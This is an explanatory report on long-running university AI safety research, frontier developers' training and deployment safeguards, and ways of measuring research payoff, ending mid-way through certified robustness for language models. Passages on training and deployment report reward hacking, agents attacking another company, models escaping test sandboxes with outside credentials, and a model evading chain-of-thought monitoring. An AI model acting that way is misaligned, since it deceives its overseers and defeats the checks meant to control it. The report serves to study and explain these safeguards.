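# What long-running university research programs in AI safety have delivered

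## The research programs and the companies they hoped to influence

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing something nobody wanted. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the systems, and university groups do a smaller part. Since about 2016, some of these groups have kept working on a few very general problems: proving that small disturbances cannot fool a system, getting a machine to work out what people want, predicting what an agent will have reason to do, and explaining why a system that learns from examples also works on new ones.

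A long-horizon program is a research agenda that university groups pursue over many years to reach a general result rather than to fix a current model. The companies these groups hoped to influence are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier practice is how these companies train, test, release and monitor those models. University work can enter frontier practice when the companies use its techniques or concepts, or hire its researchers.

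### Neural networks, training and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, passes it through many layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output, such as a label or the next word. The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers, the weights, and a large network has billions of them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a learning system by four things: the network, the data, an objective that measures how well the network does on the data, and a learning rule that changes the weights. Training means applying the learning rule over and over. In its simplest form the rule is

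θ(next) = θ(now) − η∇L(θ(now))

Here θ is all the weights together, L is the network's error on the data, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. The computer works out how each weight contributes to the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats, without anyone writing the network's eventual behaviour by hand.

People call neural networks black boxes because they are hard to understand. Simon and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the number of parts and the way they interact, since an experimenter can record every weight and every update. They also concede that engineers found today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily work, which is an awkward starting point for anyone who hopes that theory will make the models safer.

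A large language model is a very big neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. With further training, it can hold a conversation, write software, or work as an agent, taking actions such as running programs, searching files, and calling other services.

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning. The system tries something, a person or a program gives the result a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is meant to reflect what the designer wants, but it can do so poorly. If an agent can get a high score by tampering with the test instead of solving the problem, training will make tampering more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a practical form of a worry behind several of the university programs, that people may not be able to write down what they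 want well enough for a machine to optimize it.

### What the programs ask

Research on certified robustness addresses a known weakness of neural networks. Someone can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still change the network's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a long cycle in which researchers built a defence against one attack and others soon found an attack that it did not cover. Researchers in the program are studying whether certificates can end this cycle. A certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input change within a stated set, whatever method the attacker uses.

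Researchers who study assistance games ask how a machine should serve a person's goal when only the person knows what it is. They model this as a game between two players who share that goal. Reward learning is the related problem of inferring what to optimize from what people do, choose or prefer. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, has been one of the main places for research on both.

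Causal incentive analysis is a method for working out what an agent stands to gain by influencing, or knowing about, the things around it. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the utility it seeks. Researchers hope that designers could use such a graph to spot, before training the system, problems such as an incentive to manipulate the user.

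A network that fits its training data usually generalizes, meaning it also does well on new data. Researchers in the program also study why this happens and when it will stop. Some look for a generalization bound, a proven upper limit on a model's error on unseen data. Others study how training shapes what the network learns. Simon and colleagues observe that neural networks generalize better than classical theory can guarantee or explain, so theorists have spent years trying to explain what engineers could already see.

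### Why universities took up this work

A program counts as academic when university researchers choose its question, doctoral students do much of the work, and the results are published openly. CHAI fits this description closely. It is part of Berkeley's AI research laboratory and is funded by gifts from independent donors, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023). Its students published 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023. Because this work doesn't depend on shipping a product, a doctoral student can spend four years on a definition instead of fixing the faults of a model that is about to be released, as a company team must.

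The questions also suited the skills and resources universities had. They call for probability, game theory, causal inference and optimization, which mathematically trained academics know well. They also require little computing power, at least at the start, because proving a theorem requires none and a small network is enough to illustrate it. Frontier models are harder for academics to study. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) covers eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November, none of which outsiders can download. Academics can send such a model questions and study the replies, but to examine weights they have to use a model whose developer has published them or get access from the company.

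Russell, who founded CHAI, holds that one must be able to prove that an AI system will work across a wide range of expected and unexpected situations, and that seeming to work is not enough. He cites CHAI researchers who beat superhuman Go programs with a silly strategy that no human player would fall for. Ordinary measures of playing strength had not revealed this weakness.

It's fair to judge CHAI by its influence on other people's practice, because its stated objective is to turn AI research in general towards "provably beneficial systems". In October 2022 it brought 51 people, including several senior researchers from industry, to Berkeley for a government-funded workshop to draft a research agenda for building and deploying verifiable AI.

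University and company research overlap, though, which matters a good deal for some of the programs. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, co-wrote much of the work on causal incentives. People at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the key 2017 paper on training a system from human preferences. Simon, one of the theorists, lists both Berkeley and the AI company Imbue as affiliations. Universities can't take full credit for the results of these mixed programs, and an idea reaches a frontier developer much more easily when its author already works there.

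### How a frontier model comes into use

In late 2026, companies usually start building a frontier model with pretraining, in which they train a large network to predict an enormous body of text and other material. Safety work can begin at this stage, since developers can first filter out material that would help someone build a weapon. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this filtering as one of five current practices, along with post-training techniques, monitoring, access controls and evaluations before release. Companies have also begun to treat the start of pretraining as a safety decision. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it could first improve the protection of the model's weights and its standards for alignment (getting a model to act as people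 intend), according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

The company next trains the model on feedback and on checkable tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it trains the model against a reward fitted to people's comparisons of the model's outputs. Checkable tasks need no human judge, because a mathematics problem has a known answer and software either passes its tests or fails them. Agents practise long jobs this way in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to cut them off from the outside world.

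In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains what the company changed afterwards. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of this isolated environment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and relies more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access.

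Developers red-team both their models and the sandboxes that contain them, using people or other models to attack them and find weaknesses. Anthropic ran its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them impossible to solve without escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some of that drop is probably a real improvement. But the new model also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The outside testers included the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR,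 an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

The company adds further protections around the finished model. Safety classifiers are automatic filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, and access rules determine which filters apply to which users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one underlying model sold in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

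Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use. OpenAI says it now monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal one where the model can use tools. Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, because a monitor can catch a plan to cheat if the model writes it down. This protection may be weakening, since OpenAI found that its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. The blogger thezvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most. He says monitors could still, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they also see the model's actions.

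Outsiders learn most of this from the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers topics including help with chemical and biological weapons, the ability to speed up AI research, hacking, harmful requests, and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 could help make known chemical and biological weapons but falls short of the threshold for novel ones. It relies partly on judgment to reach such conclusions from test results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which discusses the next card in the series, thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, and that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed the biology threshold. He adds that the decisions are mostly good.

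A card is also selective. A company may leave out a university technique because it doesn't use the technique or because it sees no reason to mention it.

### Safety cases

On 12 October 2026, AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that capabilities had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks appear during development and not only after release. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had proposed a remedy for the training stage, borrowed from older industries.

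A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have a history of using them. The writers of a safety case must do more than report test results. They must argue from the results to the conclusion in steps that a critic can attack. If a model passed every test in a sandbox, they must still explain why its behaviour there is a guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

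OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and that ideally it would amount to a full safety case. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. By 18 November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, but this change of wording does not show that the documents had reached the aviation standard.

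The accompanying guidelines are mostly good engineering. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to clean up training tasks so that reward hacks earn no reward, keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and run live monitoring that can pause training automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, which makes their task narrower than, and rather different from, the traditional one of arguing that a finished system is fit for use.

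None of those measures is a proof. In its outlines of what safety cases could look like, Anthropic judges that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that ends in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. This standard is much weaker than the proof Russell demands, but a certificate or a generalization bound could still serve as one piece of evidence in such an argument if its assumptions hold for the model and setting in question.

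## How the payoff of research is traced and measured

A university result can be correct and widely read without making any AI system safer. A program has a payoff only if it improves safety in a way that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the program. Governments have had the same problem with publicly funded science for decades, and the methods they have tried give very different answers.

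### From seven channels to three

Salter and Martin (2001), in *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research*, reviewed the evidence on how society benefits from research done mainly to understand something. They sorted the benefits into six categories and found that their importance varied too much between fields and industries for any simple model to cover them all. Martin and Tang (2007), in *The benefits from publicly funded research*, later listed seven channels, adding social knowledge to the earlier six.

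For AI safety, the list can be shortened to techniques, shared concepts and trained researchers. A technique is an algorithm, procedure or tool that someone else can run. A shared concept is a definition, distinction or problem statement that people outside the program use to think and decide. A trained researcher is someone who learned their skills in the program and then works elsewhere. The seven channels fit into these three categories as follows.

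| Channel | Counts as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Useful knowledge | Technique or shared concept | Some knowledge is a procedure; the rest changes how people see a problem |
| Skilled graduates and researchers | Trained researcher | The skill leaves the university with the person |
| Scientific instruments and methods | Technique | Other people can run them |
| Networks and social contact | Nothing separate | Contact is a route for ideas and people |
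| Capacity to solve problems | Trained researcher | People carry this capacity from job to job |
| New firms | Technique and trained researcher | A firm affects safety through its methods and staff |
| Social knowledge | Shared concept | Managers and regulators use it to frame decisions |

The shorter list is practical because each kind of payoff leaves different evidence. A technique may appear in code or a system card, a concept in the wording of a policy, and a researcher on a company's staff list. However, the shorter list loses some detail about networks and may count the same payoff twice when a graduate brings a technique to a company.

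Assessors still have to decide how much of a benefit to credit to the research, which Martin and Tang call the attribution problem. A benefit depends partly on an innovation, the innovation partly on a technical development, and the development partly on a piece of research. If an assessor puts each of these three shares between 30% and 60%, multiplying them gives the research between 3% and 22% of the credit, which is too wide a range to settle an argument about funding.

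### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to replace such guesses with a count. Its Project Hindsight covered 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft, according to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (1969). Teams of specialists compared each system with its predecessor and listed the science and technology that the older one had not used. They asked the design engineers where these advances came from, interviewed the people the engineers named, and repeated this until they reached whoever had the original idea. They counted each novel idea, together with the work to test it, as one event. The teams worked backwards because researchers, especially in basic science, seldom know all the uses others later find for their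 results.

The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. They credited only 0.3%, or about two events, to undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve a sponsor's problem.

The department that sponsored the study had a stake in the result because it had to defend its budget. One of the claims it tested was that NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, already supported enough science for the military to cut its own spending. The study found that the department had directly funded about 85% of the events, which favored the department's case. The department's own staff had led the tracing, and the department said in the preface that it would keep asking for the necessary money.

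Hindsight's design limited how much undirected science it could count. The teams generally traced technology back no further than the predecessor system or 1945, accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935, and treated anything older as background. Yet most of the technology events relied on no science later than 1935, and many applied nineteenth-century theory directly. An engineer who used Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, for example, had no reason to name Maxwell as a source.

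Another objection is that every event had the same weight, so the transistor counted as much as a better way of welding aluminium. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering replied that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still large and leaky. That shows the transistor's usefulness depended on the other components, but not that they were equally hard to obtain. The office also estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many events.

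The office warned readers not to judge the value of all scientific knowledge from these figures, and said that people ignorant of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. It also found that about 92% of the contributors it had information on held degrees in science or engineering. It considered the education of such people an important payoff of university research, though a count of events does not measure it.

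The NSF responded with its own study, TRACES (1968), which a research institute at the Illinois Institute of Technology carried out in close collaboration with NSF staff. It followed the development of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique in chemistry. The investigators went back as far as the 1850s. They classed about 70% of the events they traced as non-mission research, a category close to Hindsight's undirected science, and found that such research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. For ferrites, the events ran from crystal chemistry in 1895 to commercial computer memory in the early 1950s.

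The NSF had as much reason to like this answer as the military had to like the other. The choice of cases favored it, since a wholly new product such as the contraceptive pill is more likely to have recent scientific roots than a new model of torpedo. A search with no firm limit on how far back it goes will also eventually reach basic science for any invention. And an early discovery found this way may not have been essential if engineers could have reached the same product by another route.

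The longer period explains only part of the gap between the studies. In TRACES, about 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones had already happened 20 years before the innovation. Out of 100 events, a search limited to 20 years would have kept about 21 of the 70 non-mission events and between 19 and 30 of the other 30. The non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to between 41% and 53%, still far above 0.3%. The rest of the difference must come from which inventions each team chose, how it searched, and what it counted as undirected.

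That last choice matters for AI safety because university safety research fits neither of Hindsight's categories well. Directed research starts from a stated problem and ends with a report to whoever posed it, while undirected research starts from an observation and ends with a report to other scientists. University safety research usually starts from a problem and ends with a report to other scientists, so the 0.3% is a poor forecast of its value. Academics have more reason to worry about a less famous Hindsight finding, that three-quarters of the events credited to universities came from attached centres, such as MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, or from programs with a recognisable mission. The office also found that results reached engineers largely through personal contact, which a group far from any frontier developer may not have.

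Both studies began with successes, so neither could show how much research had failed. Hindsight's planners wanted an index of value per dollar of research but never got one, partly because a single advance was used in many weapons and worked only in combination with others. Following a university program's results forward is slower, but it also reveals the failures.

### What citations measure

Each Hindsight team had about three months to trace one weapon system. Counting papers takes much less work. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, and used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities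 (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

The universities contributed to 795 of the safety papers and the companies to 383. For most comparisons, Strauss and colleagues divided credit by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors were from OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. On this measure, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Across all the generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22.

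The dataset barely covers the long-horizon programs, so this result is less bad for the universities than it looks. Strauss and colleagues searched one of their two main sources, a database of research papers, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". A proof about an image classifier may well contain none of these. The dataset also starts in 2020, which, as with Hindsight, excludes much of the early work, including the 2017 paper on training a system from human preferences.

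A single missing paper can also change the totals substantially. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations for all generative AI research by nearly three-quarters. They also left out system cards. They concede that citation counts don't measure originality and that in many areas academics establish the basic concepts that companies then refine.

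A citation shows only that the writer of one paper mentioned another. The writer may have used the method or broken it. A company engineer who builds the method into a training system and publishes nothing adds no citation. Such cases may become more common, since Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Citations also undercount the use of shared concepts, because people stop citing an idea once everyone knows it, as electrical engineers have with Ohm's law.

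Citations are still decent evidence of attention among people who write papers. If hardly anyone has cited a technique after several years, it probably hasn't spread far through open research. Tracing its use inside companies requires other evidence.

### The adoption scale

For a technique, the adoption scale records how far it has travelled towards frontier practice. It has four steps:

1. **Published.** The researchers have described the technique openly.
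2. **Reproduced by others.** An independent group has run it and obtained similar results.
3. **Tested on a large language model.** Somebody has tried it on the kind of system that frontier developers build, though perhaps a much smaller one.
4. **Used by a frontier developer.** A company uses it to train, test, release or monitor its models.

Many techniques can stall before the third step, because a calculation that is easy for a small image network may be infeasible for a model with billions of weights. The fourth step needs evidence such as a system card, a technical report or a credible account from inside the company. A company author on the paper isn't enough, since company researchers try many things that never reach a product. Techniques can also skip steps, because a frontier developer may use a method invented by one of its own researchers before anyone has reproduced it. It therefore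 makes sense to record the highest step for which there is evidence.

"No visible adoption" means that nobody outside the companies has found signs that a method is used. "Shown not to be used" is a much stronger claim and requires positive evidence, such as a developer's statement that it tried the method and dropped it. Because companies publish selectively, the weaker verdict will be common. It is still some evidence that a company doesn't use the method if the company describes its other safeguards at length in successive cards and never mentions this one.

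The scale measures use, and a technique in use may do little for safety. RLHF has reached the fourth step, but that alone doesn't show how much safer it has made the models. The effects of shared concepts and trained researchers need separate evidence, from documents and from researchers' careers.

### Credit for arriving early

A technique can reach the fourth step and still earn its inventors little credit if the company would soon have had something equally good without them. To address this question, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked research managers at US firms what share of their new products and processes depended on recent academic research. Martin and Tang report his conclusion that about 10% could not have been developed without that research, at least not without a significant delay. Including delay matters because someone else would eventually have made most discoveries.

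For a technique with a steady benefit, the sum is simple:

credit = b × (t₀ − t₁)

Here b is the benefit per year, t₁ is the date the developer starts using the technique, and t₀ is the date it would have started using an equivalent without the university program.

In a hypothetical case, a university group publishes a tool in January 2024, a frontier developer adopts it at once, and it prevents ten serious failures a year. Without the group, nobody would have built such a tool until January 2026. The group made the tool available two years early, so its credit is 2 × 10 = 20 failures prevented. Crediting the group with every failure the tool had prevented by January 2034 would instead give a total of 100.

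If a team at the company would have finished its own version in July 2024, the university's version arrived only six months early. Its credit then falls from 20 to 5, even though the tool, its adoption and its citations are unchanged. If an assessor thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, the expected credit is the average, 12.5.

Delays between research and use also change the credit. Suppose the company needs a year to adapt the university's tool to its largest models. With no rival team, it starts in January 2025 instead of January 2026, and the credit is ten. With the rival team, the company is running its own version by July 2024, before the academic one is ready, and the credit is zero. The university paper might still have reached the second or third step of the adoption scale and collected hundreds of citations.

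It also matters why the company team was close to the same result. Its members may have taken up the problem because the university program had defined it, or its leader may have trained there. In that case, the company would also have been slower without the program, and the university deserves some of the credit for the shared concept or the researcher's training. Credit for a program therefore has to be calculated separately from credit for a single paper. If two university groups in the same program find the same method in the same month, removing either one would not delay the method, but removing both might delay it by two years.

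An assessor has to estimate t₀ from company papers, the dates of similar discoveries, and engineers' recollections. Martin and Tang caution that research managers may have incomplete knowledge or biased views, and a company team has an obvious motive to say that it was already close to the same discovery. Dates are harder to embellish, and when two groups publish the same idea within months of each other, any head start was probably short.

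## Certified robustness: proofs that small input changes cannot alter the output

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Finding one takes almost the same mathematics as training, except that the attacker adjusts the input, not the weights, until the answer changes. Networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence.

Cullen and colleagues describe a cycle in which new defences are repeatedly broken. Adversarial training, which teaches a network the right answers to attacked inputs, stopped attacks that made a single adjustment, but other researchers then built attacks that made several adjustments in a row. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's outputs, countered those until researchers broke it too. The attacker has the easier job because a defence fails if even one attack works.

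To say which changes a certificate covers, researchers need to measure the distance between two inputs. An image is a list of brightness values, so they can take the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ distance), or square all the changes, add them up and take the square root (the ℓ2 distance). For text, they usually count changed words. The certified radius is the distance within which the network's output provably stays the same.

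### Following the bounds through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces each input number with the range it could take, then works out the range of every later number, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The network labels the input "cat" if y is above zero and "dog" otherwise. For the input x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4, the hidden neurons have values 1.0 and 0.2, so y is 0.8 and the label is "cat".

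Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. This means y is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Since that is above zero, no attack of this size can change the output from cat to dog.

If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.25, the same calculation puts h₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.7. The lower bound on y is then −0.2, so the proof fails. But no attack can succeed, because the lowest y that any allowed input produces is 0.3. Interval propagation gives a lower bound than this because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.35, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.85, and x₁ can't be both.

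Convex relaxation keeps track of how the neurons depend on the same inputs. The difficulty is the bend in max(0, z), so the method replaces the bend with straight lines that enclose it. In the example, z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.7, and over that range h₂ is never more than 0.7z + 0.21. The other neuron is always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Putting these together gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.7(x₁ − x₂) − 0.21 = 0.3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 0.21

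The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.35, x₂ = 0.15, where it equals 0.15. This is below the true minimum of 0.3 but still above zero, so the certificate holds.

In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, and separately Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, used convex relaxations to train networks to have good worst-case bounds as well as good answers. This makes the finished network much easier to certify, but the designer has to change the training process and cannot use some kinds of network. Time and memory also grow with the size of the model, because the computer must calculate bounds for every layer.

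A verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.3. If x₁ is smaller, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. Each neuron whose output could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so twenty such neurons can produce more than a million. Good verifiers use tight bounds to rule out most cases without examining them.

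### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the version that has since performed best. It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
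2. Run the network on each copy and return the most common answer. From here on, this vote counts as the model's answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a cautious lower limit on the probability of the winning answer, pA, and a cautious upper limit on that of the runner-up, pB.
4. Calculate the certified radius, measured as ℓ2 distance:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

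The method works because changing the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. More noise therefore gives more protection, but only while the network can still recognise the image. If doubling σ to 1 cut the vote from 90–10 to 70–30, the radius would fall from 0.64 to 0.52.

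Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at a radius of 127/255, or about 0.5. This means that 49% of the test photographs were classified correctly and provably stayed so under any change within that radius. At the time, no other certified defence had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. Later researchers cleaned the noisy copies before classifying them. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) credit Carlini and colleagues with first doing this in 2022 using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. With this change, certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 71% at a radius of 0.5.

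The number of copies limits how large the radius can be. If σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, this shows at 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies the radius rises to 1.91, an increase of about half for a hundred times the computing. Each answer now takes thousands of runs instead of one, though the runs are independent, so an operator can spread them over many processors, each with only enough memory to hold the model.

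An ℓ2 certificate of a given radius also protects less against changes spread across a larger image. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate of radius r covers a change spread over all d brightness values only up to r/√d per value. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so a radius of 127/255 covers about a third of one step per value on a scale of 255 brightness steps. Covering a full step everywhere would take a radius of 1.52, about three times as large, while a small picture with 3,072 values would need only 0.22. A sizeable certificate for a large image can therefore fail to cover changes that no viewer would see.

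### The verification contest and small networks

Researchers who work on bound propagation and related methods have compared their tools in an annual contest since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool receives a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output must satisfy, and has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. It earns 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers rent computers of equal cost for all the teams.

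*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports 20 problem sets, and the 2025 edition had 25. Eight teams entered in 2025 and seven finished. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding violations in the other 1,082. The best tools now work in much the same way, passing linear bounds through the network on graphics processors and using branch and bound where the bounds are too loose. The seventh edition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon.

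The networks vary enormously in size, and most are very small by current standards.

| Network in the 2025 contest | Task | Weights | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Collins Aerospace maintenance networks | Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Vision transformers | Recognising small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
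| VGG16 | Recognising photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

Verifiers can at least attempt a network as large as VGG16, though some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are more relevant to frontier models, because language models use the same basic design. To make the transformers manageable, contributors cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to bound. The resulting networks recognise only about 60% of their test images correctly.

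Verification is much better suited to small control networks. A controller with five inputs may have a short list of properties that engineers want to hold across its whole input range, and a verifier can check all of them. Collins Aerospace supplied its maintenance networks because aviation authorities must approve safety-critical software, and the company wanted a realistic test for future aircraft systems. One of its properties requires the predicted life of a part to change in the right direction as the sensor readings change. The contribution shows that a manufacturer is interested in verification, but not that it uses verified networks in flight.

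A proof about a controller also doesn't establish what the aircraft or car will do, since each action changes the next input. Sasaki (2026) reports on a sister contest that tests this closed loop of network and machine. Proofs about perception are harder still. In one problem set, a robot's camera may move forward or back by only 0.01 millimetres, or turn by only 0.00025 degrees, which is much less than a real robot moves between two pictures.

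The contest also exposed a problem with the proofs. Computers round numbers, so the same input can produce slightly different outputs on different processors, and a few violations appeared on one machine but not on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the count of wrong or unsupported results rose from 2 to 20 for the fourth-placed tool and from none to 19 for another. The winner had none under either rule. The tool with the most, 437, tests sample points instead of proving anything, and its author acknowledges that its "safe" verdicts are unsound.

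A sound verification method can still be implemented in faulty software. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that verifiers are complex programs whose bugs could undermine their results. The researchers work on proofs that a separate, reliable program can check. The contest's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every entrant.

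### Why a certified answer can still be wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input that would get a different answer, but it does not show that the current answer is right. A network that labeled every picture a cat would have a certificate of unlimited size for every picture, including pictures of dogs. An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate.

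How much this matters depends on how far the attacker moved the image. Suppose an operator receives an image and certifies the answer to a radius of 0.5. If an attacker had moved the image by 0.3, the original would lie within that radius and get the same answer, so the attack would have achieved nothing. If the attacker had moved it by 1.2, the original would lie outside the radius. The certificate would still be true, but it would be of no use to the operator, who can't tell the two cases apart.

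Certificates protect against attackers who stay within the radius, as the mathematics claims. Cullen and colleagues accept this but object that attackers don't have to stay there. Rotating a picture slightly hardly changes how it looks but can change many brightness values a lot, and the usual certificates don't cover it. Published figures for certified accuracy hide the problem, because researchers know the correct label of every test image and count only the right answers, while a system in use has no such labels.

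They also point out that an attacker who can see a certificate learns where not to search. Operators should therefore show certificates only to people they trust. They judge that research projects on certification remain at "low levels of technology readiness", with too few cost comparisons between methods for a buyer to choose one.

Cullen and colleagues answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other precautions. They support this prediction about user behavior mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees, which companies have an incentive to use as advertising. The prediction may well be right, but a careful operator could avoid the problem by treating a certificate as one safeguard among several. Such an operator could do little, though, about the mismatch between small mathematical distances and what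 attackers actually do.

### From images to language models

Most of the older proof methods require too much computation to use on a language model, so researchers have turned to smoothing. They can't add Gaussian noise to words, so they hide random words instead, run the model on many such copies of the text and take the most common output. If an attacker changes one word, the copies in which that word is hidden don't change.

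This sets a strict limit. Suppose a sentence has n = 20 words, of which each copy shows s = 16, and the attacker changes d words. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)

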